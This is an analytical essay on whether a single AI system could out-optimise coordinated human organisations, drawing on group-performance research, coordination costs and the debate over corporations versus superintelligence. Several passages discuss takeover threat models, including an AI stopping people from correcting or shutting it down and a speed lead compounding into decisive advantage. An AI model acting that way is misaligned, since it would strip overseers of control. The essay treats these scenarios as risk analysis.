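# Whether a single AI system can concentrate optimisation power beyond coordinated human organisations

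## What would it mean for one AI system to concentrate optimisation power?

Optimisation power is the ability of a process to steer towards a small set of outcomes that would rarely occur by chance. A chess champion steers towards winning positions, an aircraft manufacturer towards arrangements of metal and wire that fly, and natural selection towards genomes that help organisms reproduce. Writers on AI risk often prefer the term to "intelligence" because it concerns only what a process brings about, so they can discuss a machine's optimisation power without settling whether it really thinks.

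Human organisations such as firms, governments, armies and whole scientific fields hold a great deal of optimisation power, but they keep one another in check, partly because none of them can outthink all the rest. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes a corporation as surrounded by rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and at least as well. The entry argues that an AI system might escape this check because it could think much faster than people do, work as one large mind where a firm needs many small ones that talk to each other, and add perfectly cooperative copies of itself whenever more computers became available.

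The claim matters for catastrophic risk because strong optimisation can make a badly stated goal dangerous. Designers cannot write down everything people care about, so they give a system a proxy, a simpler goal that roughly tracks the real one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising such a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy's description is astronomically long. If the agent's capabilities are more tightly limited, even a short description can leave the world better off than it is now. The concentration of optimisation power therefore matters even if nobody intends harm, and so does whether anyone else has enough of it to intervene.

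### Counting optimisation in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation power in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how well they serve the goal of the process. Find the outcome that did happen. Then work out the probability that a random draw would have done at least as well, and turn that probability into bits:

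optimisation power = log₂ (1 / probability of doing at least this well by chance)

If 1 in 1,024 random outcomes would reach the target, hitting it takes 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of hitting the target at random.

Random search can also produce bits of optimisation, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed. The best of a million random candidates is typically near the top millionth, which is about 20 bits. Two million draws give about 21 bits, and a billion give about 30. John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) applies this arithmetic to hiring. Finding a person who passes *k* bits' worth of tests means testing about 2 to the power *k* people, so an employer who tested everyone on Earth would run out of candidates at about 34 bits.

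A search takes far fewer tries when the problem divides into parts that can be tested separately. Suppose a design has ten independent parts, and 1 in 1,024 random versions of each part works. A blind search over whole designs needs about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, a number with 31 digits. Testing each part separately takes about 10,000 tries to reach the same 100-bit target. Much of the effectiveness of an organisation or an AI team depends on whether the task divides in this way and whether anyone can check the parts.

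### What the bits leave out

The most obvious omission is the time and resources used. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if these are ignored, the best algorithm is usually to try every possibility. In the same essay, Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for the result.

The score also depends on what counts as chance. If chance means guessing at random, a burglar who reads the code off a note stuck to a safe scores 13 bits for opening a four-digit lock and 27 for an eight-digit one, even though both take the same effort and skill. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by scoring outcomes against a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing. One commenter replied that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem, which seems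 right.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes earns about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two ways of accounting for how good each outcome is, but neither works. With one, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. With the other, doubling the numbers that express the agent's preferences doubles its measured power, even though the preferences have not changed.

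Newer work avoids some of these problems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats power as a number *k* attached to an optimiser. At *k* = 0 the probabilities of outcomes stay as they were. As *k* rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value any outcome offers. This approach accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but *k* has no natural unit, because the conditions still hold if its scale is stretched or squeezed. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) fix the compute budget and count the bits of extra information an AI system needs to reconstruct a target such as a chess move or a protein sequence. Fewer is better. In all five of their small experiments, adding components of the kind AI agents use lowered the count.

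For comparing an AI system with organisations, the measure's most awkward gap is that it doesn't separate intelligence from wealth and position. A dull person with an inherited fortune can bring about more unlikely things than a brilliant person with no money, and so scores more bits. One reader raised this under *Measuring Optimization Power*, and another answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone pays for the work of its engineers. Inherited knowledge causes a similar problem. Yudkowsky conceded in the discussion of *Optimization* that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as its builders. Developers train AI systems on human writing, so some of the credit for any AI result belongs to the people who produced that writing.

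A more useful baseline than random noise is the spread of results that competent organisations, with the same published knowledge, would get on the same task. An AI result that only one in a thousand of them could match would then be worth about 10 bits *beyond* organisations, and the claim about AI systems concerns this surplus. In practice nobody can calculate it. Yudkowsky made the same point about most real-world problems, and the evidence is reported in test scores, hours and dollars.

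### Weights, tokens and compute

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions or answers. Training compute is the computation this takes. A developer trains each model once, and the result is a file. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and each copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas a firm cannot copy its best engineer.

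Each time the finished model works on a problem, it uses further computation, called inference compute. The model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than an English word. Each token it writes depends on the ones before, so the steps of a single run must happen in order (serial work), but many runs can happen at the same time (parallel work). Each run has a context window, a limit on how much text the model can take into account at once.

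Developers charge for inference by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable public model. In 2026 Anthropic twice had teams of AI agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. An agent is a running instance of a model that acts in steps, uses tools and reacts to the results. According to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the first attempt took about 6 billion output tokens and the second about 2 billion. At list price, 2 billion output tokens cost $80,000, not counting input tokens.

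### What counts as one system

A single integrated system, for the purposes of the claim, is any AI computation directed at one objective. That covers some very different arrangements.

The range of possible systems starts with a single model working in a single context window. All its information about the task is in one place, and it doesn't have to pass any of it to other workers. The window limits how much it can hold, and it can work only as fast as it can generate tokens one after another.

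At the next level, one model directs others. In Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent sends out subagents, each with its own context window, to explore different parts of a question in parallel and condense their findings for the lead. The agents need not share weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* (2025) reports that the lead was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

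Groups of equal copies with nobody in charge are at the far end of the range. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave swarms of agents separate virtual machines, a shared forum and a shared code repository, and asked each swarm to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The basic instruction was only to form teams and work together. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention.

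Real projects shift between these arrangements. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the second Fermat run, which used a thousand agents with general-purpose tools and a shared database. The run began with one lead and 999 helpers, and the lead assigned statements to groups of 16 or 17. iXBT reports that as the work went on, the helpers increasingly created and took on their own subtasks without waiting for orders.

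A sceptic could fairly call a thousand agents with a task database and a code repository an organisation staffed by software. The question is then whether the agents spend as much effort as people do on dividing, communicating and reconciling work instead of doing it. For an AI working in a single context window, the question is whether it can become large enough to do the work alone. Success in one case is weak evidence about the other.

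### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. The EA Forum's entries on these forms define a speed superintelligence as a system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. They define a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of anything that exists now.

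Corporations come closest to the collective form, but according to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists probably could not have come up with general relativity. AI developers can pursue all three forms. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, anyone with the money can run more copies, and a new generation of models may be able to do things the previous one could not do at any speed.

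*Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares thinking faster with adding more people. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the work or communicate with other members. It considers a possible exception for groups whose members have different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try those approaches in turn. The guide summarises Bostrom as saying that each form of superintelligence is best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others, so their reach is the same in the long run. That may be right, but it is little help in judging a system that exists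 today and has a deadline.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom never properly defines intelligence and uses three different conceptions of it. Asking what a system achieves, and with what resources, avoids most of that dispute.

### Best result, cost and influence

"Could one AI system outdo coordinated human organisations?" can mean several things, and arguments often slide from one to another.

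Concentrating optimisation power can mean being able to reach a better result than human organisations can, regardless of the resources used. By this measure, an AI system that proves a theorem no university department could prove has outperformed those departments on that task, even if it needed a thousand failed attempts first.

The comparison can also be about the result per unit of cost or time, which may reverse the answer. In Anthropic's internal tests, the research system with helpers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. But The Decoder reports that such runs use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that the number of tokens used explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. A system can also do better per hour but worse per dollar. Anthropic charges double for fast mode,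 which produces up to two and a half times as much text per hour but half as much per dollar. A firm on a budget would therefore rank the same two systems differently from a government that needs results quickly in a crisis.

Influence over the world is a third matter, and it depends on money, legal authority, physical access and how others respond. A system can be the best at solving problems and still have very little influence. Most existing measurements are of results and costs, but the fear of catastrophe is about influence, so drawing conclusions about influence from those measurements requires a separate argument.

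Influence may not fit on a single scale. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of ranking situations by how much power they give an agent, and finds many pairs of situations that none of the four can rank. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates and a drug company can design a vaccine, but neither can do what the other does. It is unclear which has more power until someone specifies the events at stake. For catastrophic risk, these events are fairly specific: an AI system stops people from correcting it or shutting it down, or does enormous damage before anyone manages to.

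## What can human organisations do that individuals cannot, and what holds them back?

Nobody could build an airliner alone, because nobody could learn all the trades it takes. A manufacturer can build one by hiring thousands of people who each specialise in one trade. Specialisation is probably the largest gain from organising people, and it helps even with simple products. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2016) gives the example of a pencil, which takes many separate processes, each slow to learn.

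Groups also work in parallel. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but they can't get a single patient through therapy in a tenth of the time, because each session builds on the one before.

Pooling judgement helps when nobody is sure of the answer. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out a simple case, now called the jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per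 cent of the time. The gain from adding voters also depends on their independence. If all 101 take their answer from the same newspaper, the majority is no more reliable than a single voter.

A group can also collect many proposals and keep the best. If each of four people has a 25 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 68 per cent. This only helps if the group can recognise the right answer, which is much harder with a business plan than with a crossword.

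### Groups against individuals

AI Impacts looked at seven studies that compared groups with individuals or with other groups. Groups mostly did better than individuals. In a 1932 experiment, four-person groups solved far more logic and word problems than people working alone. In a 1938 experiment, groups did better at solving crosswords but not at composing them. A 1952 study used puzzles like twenty questions and found that groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

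Some of this advantage may come from having four people try each problem instead of one. A fairer test would compare a group with the best of four people working separately. Discussion itself also seems to have helped in the 1932 study. On the last two problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had spotted the mistake.

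In a much larger trial in 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game against "the World". Microsoft (1999), which ran the game online, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. They had 24 hours to vote on each reply to Kasparov, and the move with the most votes was played. After four months and 62 moves, 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign.

The World lost to Kasparov, but it played much better than most of its members could have alone. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the world* attributes this to how the players coordinated. The votes were of mixed quality, and on one move 2.4 per cent were for illegal moves. But Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of four official advisers, read the public forum, corresponded with grandmasters and kept a public tree of possible moves and the best replies to them. From move 10 to move 50, the World played whatever she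 recommended.

Some of Nielsen's readers thought the crowd deserved little credit. One, a tournament player, argued that Krush and a few grandmasters had done the real work, and that a day per move took away much of Kasparov's advantage in calculating at the board. Another, who had voted in the game, recalled ignoring the other advisers from about move 18. Nielsen answered that many people had fed ideas to Krush. On either account, the World did well because one well-informed person chose among other people's ideas. That is much closer to a firm with a manager than to Condorcet's jury.

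Later crowds have also failed to beat champions. In 2025 more than 143,000 players, with five coaches, drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that they avoided giving away a piece on move five by only 700 votes. According to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024, and Carlsen beat a crowd of fellow Norwegians in 2014. Chess suits a single mind unusually well, because someone has to judge each position as a whole and there is little room for specialists.

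### Speech is slow

People coordinate mostly through language, which they produce and absorb slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) and found that speech in each carries about 39 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each Spanish syllable is easier to predict and so carries less information.

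At 39 bits per second, an hour of uninterrupted talk conveys about 18 kilobytes. Ten people in a meeting must share that hour, because only one can usefully speak at a time.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour generally runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

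The two estimates for speech are closer than they look because they assume different amounts of context. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. The figure of one bit per character is for a reader who uses much more of the preceding text, and speech carries less new information when a listener can predict more of it. Using that figure, Zheng and Meister estimate that a presenter speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys 13 bits per second.

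The low information rate of speech matters less between people who already share a lot of knowledge. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal if both people share a language, a history and a situation, because the speaker only has to update what the listener already knows. Two surgeons who have operated together for years need few words, but a new colleague needs the background first, which takes a long time to convey at a few dozen bits per second.

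### Links and layers

The number of pairs of people who could talk to each other grows much faster than the number of people. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500. If everyone in a large organisation had to consult everyone else, they would have little time for other work.

Hierarchy solves most of this problem. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 supervisors, who report to 10 managers, who report to one head. These 1,111 people need only 1,110 reporting links, whereas connecting every pair would take 616,605.

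Hierarchies lose information as they pass it along. If each worker writes one page a week, and each supervisor and manager condenses ten pages into one, the head reads ten pages that stand in for a thousand. If a supervisor leaves out a detail that looks minor, the head never sees it, even if the head would have seen at once why it mattered. Messages between workers lose information too, since a question from one worker to another under a different manager passes through five other people. People may also soften bad news as they pass it up.

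Shared records partly solve this problem. Thousands of players could look up a line of play in Krush's analysis tree at the same time, without asking anyone. But someone has to keep such a record accurate, and each person can only read it at human speed, which Zheng and Meister list as 28 to 45 bits per second.

### Adding people to a job

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New programmers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes experienced programmers away from their own work. Managers also have to divide the tasks again, and each new person adds to the communication needed to coordinate the work.

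A small example shows when the rule holds. Five programmers have ten weeks of work left, and their manager adds five new programmers. For the first four weeks the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original programmers' time. After that all ten work at full speed, and the team finishes in eight weeks instead of ten. If only five weeks of work had been left, the enlarged team would have taken five and a half. Extra people help if they arrive early enough to make up for the time spent training them, but managers are most tempted to hire when a project is already late.

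Groups can lose effort even on a job that needs no training. Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had men pull on a rope alone and in groups, and published the results in 1913. In groups of eight, each man pulled only about half as hard as he did alone. Part of the loss comes from people not pulling at the same instant, and part comes from slacking. Alan Ingham and colleagues demonstrated the slacking in 1974 by blindfolding volunteers who were pulling alone and telling them that others were pulling with them. The volunteers pulled less hard when they believed they had help.

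### Unshared facts and divided interests

A group may fail to use what its members know. For example, a hiring committee of three might be choosing between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths, but each member knows of only two, and no two members know of the same one. Candidate B has three strengths, all known to every member. Each member therefore initially prefers B, although the committee's combined knowledge favours A. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups a problem of this kind in 1985, and most chose the worse candidate. Members talked mainly about the facts they had in common. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

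Members may also want different things. A manager who owns 1 per cent of a firm and spends $100,000 of its money on a finer office bears only $1,000 of the cost. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict between managers and owners in 1976. Owners can pay for audits and managers can accept contracts that limit their freedom, but some loss remains. Bonuses can also misfire because they reward a proxy for what the owners want. For example, staff who earn a bonus for the number of sales they make have a reason to sell to customers who will never pay. Copies of one AI model might avoid these conflicts of interest, but only if they share a goal.

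The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms stop growing because of the cost of coordination. The newsletter Pathways AI summarises his paper *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) as describing a balance between the cost of coordinating people inside an organisation and the cost of doing business in a market. For example, a bakery that needs deliveries can employ a driver or pay a courier. Employing a driver saves the owner from finding couriers, agreeing prices and enforcing contracts, but adds one more person to supervise. A firm keeps taking on work until the next task would cost as much to manage inside as to buy outside.

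On this account, organisations have no fixed size limit. Pathways AI argues that information technology has lowered both costs, but the internal one by more, and that this has produced very large firms. Any limit also applies only to a single firm. An aircraft maker that buys its engines benefits from another firm's engineers without managing them, so comparisons of AI with "human organisations" should include networks of suppliers.

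### How fast does progress grow with the number of workers?

Economists who study research often fold all these losses into one number. They assume that

rate of progress = constant × *N*^λ

where *N* is the number of workers, or the amount of research effort, and λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many workers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, twice as many workers are about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes more than three times as many workers. Ringelmann's eight men, who pulled like four, correspond to a λ of two thirds.

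| λ | Speed of 1,000 workers, compared with one | Labour per result, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 times | 501 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 126 times |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 16 times |
| 0.85 | 355 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 time |

With λ at 0.6, a thousand workers finish in a week what would take one worker more than a year, but each result requires about 16 times as much labour.

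The studies of human research listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) put the exponent on research effort anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. Two studies of American patents by Samuel Kortum gave values between 0.12 and 0.3, while Porter and Stern's estimates for OECD countries ran from 0.2 to 0.85, depending on the model. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of earlier estimates, found diminishing returns that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, describes as fairly strong. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and it includes researchers duplicating one another's work.

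Much of the spread probably arises because economists measure research input in either researchers or dollars, and output in either patents or productivity. The estimates also describe industries and countries, where rival firms keep secrets and repeat each other's experiments, so one well-run laboratory might waste less. A λ of 0.6 is therefore a reasonable illustration for human research, towards the generous end of the range, but it may be wrong for AI agents.

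### Do large teams produce less original work?

The formula also treats all progress as the same kind of thing. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, argued that size changes the kind of work a team does. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 using a disruption index. For papers, the index sorts later work into three groups:

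disruption = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers cite the paper but not the work it built on. A score near −1 means they nearly always cite both, so the paper developed an existing idea.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier draft by the same authors, reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained in a comparison of the same scientists' work in teams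 of different sizes, controlling for subject. Small teams also drew more on old and unpopular work.

Those percentages make the effect look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues ranked papers by percentile, and most papers score so close to zero that a tiny difference in the index can move a paper far up the ranking. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) used the scores themselves and allowed for the growth in citations over time. It found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25.

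Huang and Xie (October 2026) challenged the disruption index itself in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argued that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list automatically lowers a paper's score because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of those references. When they randomly deleted references until all team sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They then proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They also found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers, a result that doesn't depend on either index.

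Lin, Yang and Wu soon replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), which showed that the new index is also biased. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, so a highly cited paper with many little-cited references looks disruptive almost regardless of what it contributed. The new index classed as disruptive 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old one had classed as developing earlier ideas.

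Lin and colleagues' defence of the original finding is weaker. They found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams were more likely than those by single authors to be in the bottom 5 per cent for disruption. This shows that teams produce more work that strongly develops existing ideas, but not that they produce less of the most disruptive work. Lin and colleagues themselves report that Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both ends of the scale.

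*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) is the best guide to how much team size affects scores on the original disruption index and its variants. Leibel and Bornmann ran 60 statistical models, which they considered equally plausible, on papers from 2000 to 2005. Every model compared papers by the same author. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of the models, but going from two authors to seven lowered the score by only about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the threshold of the most disruptive tenth was about 30 per cent of a standard deviation, so differences between authors mattered far more than team size.

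## Are corporations a good guide to what a superintelligent AI could do?

Boeing can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone, and it can keep designing airliners after all those engineers have retired. Some writers conclude that superhuman agents already exist and that people have lived alongside them for centuries. On this view, a superintelligent AI would be another such agent, and the record of corporations would be evidence about what it could do.

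In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benthall counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. By that definition, Benthall argues, many organisations are far better than any individual at the skills their goals require, and they try to get smarter by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, had told Benthall that no organisation beats people at everything, and that its members' brains must fit inside skulls while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that an oil company doesn't need to compose music, and that organisations own warehouses of computers too.

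The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to criticise business. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that machines with so little insight into their own behaviour were already everywhere, and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

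Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested the usual argument for catastrophic AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". The argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control. Most of it still seemed to work for corporations, although few people expect a corporation to end humanity. If something makes corporations safer, such as their human staff or their muddled goals, Grace thinks the argument about AI should include it. This is a fair point, and Arbital's article on corporations and superintelligences is the most detailed attempt to address it.

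### Aircraft and Go

Arbital's reply grants that organisations are superhuman at work that divides into parts, such as designing an airliner. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft probably would not have played Go far above the level of its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Kasparov beat the World team at chess.

The evidence for this claim about organisations is good. Arbital goes further, claiming that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, so corporations are often worse strategists than their own chief executives. That is much less certain, because Arbital offers no measurements and much strategic work can be divided. For example, a retailer can try a new price in fifty towns at once.

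A corporation did reach superhuman Go, by building a machine that could play it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. This supports Benthall's decision to count the computers, but it also supports Arbital's position, since Google could not have got the same result by hiring more Go players.

Grace's own examples show that the answer depends heavily on the task. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. Adding an AI system somewhat smarter than von Neumann wouldn't have cut that to an afternoon. But suppose the hardest mathematical problem any person can solve is at level 9, and society has no way of combining people to solve one at level 10. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would then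 be better than all of humanity at that task, despite being only slightly better than the best human.

### More ideas or better ones

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, drew the difference between corporations and a superintelligent AI as a set of curves showing ability across tasks. Each specialist's curve has a narrow peak. A team of specialists covers a wide range of tasks, but it is no better at any one task than its best member. Miles expects that an AI could cover a wider range than the team and also be better at each task.

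Groups can also collect ideas and keep the best, and Miles simulated how far this gets them. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone's ideas are independent and the group always recognises the best one, its quality averages out as follows:

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
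| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

(Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. Those fit a standard deviation of about 10, but the returns diminish in the same way.)

A human group would need a couple of million members to keep up with an AI whose *ordinary* idea scored 200, because only about 1 in 3.5 million human ideas is that good. The simulation shows what would follow if someone built such an AI, but not whether anyone will. A thousand attempts by the same AI model bring the same diminishing returns as a thousand people, so an AI team's success through sheer number of attempts is not evidence that its average idea is better.

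Real groups do worse than the table shows, because people tend to have similar ideas and don't always recognise the best one. Miles's example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. A committee of Go players would probably have voted it down. This limits groups less than it might seem, because they don't have to understand an idea that they can easily test. A chemical company can adopt a catalyst because it works in the laboratory, even if nobody knows why. But there is no such test for a company's merger or a government's war plan.

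### Speed

According to Arbital, corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, because extra staff can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Miles compares a corporation to sending a computer disk by post, which delivers a great deal of information but takes days to arrive. Miles also thinks this slowness is partly why governments can control corporations at all.

This is hard to dispute as a statement about human thought. It is less true of organisations with computers, since a trading firm's software can react to a price long before any of its staff could read it. The corresponding claim about AI is already partly true. Language models write much faster than people do, although the speed helps less when someone has to check the result.

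Arbital then argues that a small lead could become an enormous one. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its system begins to think a thousand times faster than a person. Those two months would contain about 167 years of thinking at human speed. The lead grows this much only if thinking is what limits the project's progress. If the project is waiting for a clinical trial, a new chip factory or a long training run, the extra years of thought may be worth very little. Arbital makes its conclusion depend on the returns to further thinking, but most of the disagreement is about how large those returns are.

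### One big brain

Arbital's most distinctive reply is that some problems may need "one BIG brain". A company that needs more thinking has to hire more people, who can share their thoughts only by putting them into words. An AI developer could instead build a larger system whose parts all exchange information directly.

To see why this might matter, suppose the solution to a detective story depends on noticing that two details in a thousand pages of evidence contradict each other. One reader who remembers everything has a chance of noticing the contradiction. If a hundred readers divide the pages at random, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the two details go to different people. The readers can write summaries for one another, but each has to guess which details to include before anyone knows which ones matter.

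We know that organisations are limited on problems that have to be solved within one mind, because nobody can join two brains together, but it is a prediction that a larger AI would keep getting better at them. Arbital mostly assumes that many *important* problems are of this kind, and the engineer Eric Drexler gives reasons to doubt it.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that large tasks tend to divide naturally into distinct parts. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit even if human brains had no limits. A single AI that ran the company would have to recreate the same division of labour inside itself, where nobody could inspect it. Drexler points to a translation system in which one component sends each sentence fragment to a few of several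 thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of language without being assigned different jobs.

Drexler concludes from this that AI could become superhuman at practically everything as a collection of services, including services that build new services, without forming a single mind with a single goal. A single large language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this weakens the case against putting broad abilities into one system. But developers also give models narrow roles and connect them to one another, much as he described.

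The translation example also supports Arbital's position more than Drexler acknowledges. Its specialists were trained together and pass numbers to each other instead of sentences, so they avoid most of what makes a company's departments hard to coordinate. A thousand AI services that one operator directs at one objective would still be a single integrated system. Drexler gives good reasons to think superhuman AI need not be one agent, but he doesn't show that it would be no better than a firm.

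### Is intelligence a social product?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will be one giant mind. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let people run systems that none of them understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, under institutions that let some agents check others.

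Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from the institutions that deliver them.

The history is convincing evidence about people but weaker evidence about AI, because nobody in recorded history could enlarge or copy a brain, so improvements had to come from somewhere else. An AI model also begins with much of what society has written down, and in this respect it starts closer to Bob than to Alice. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

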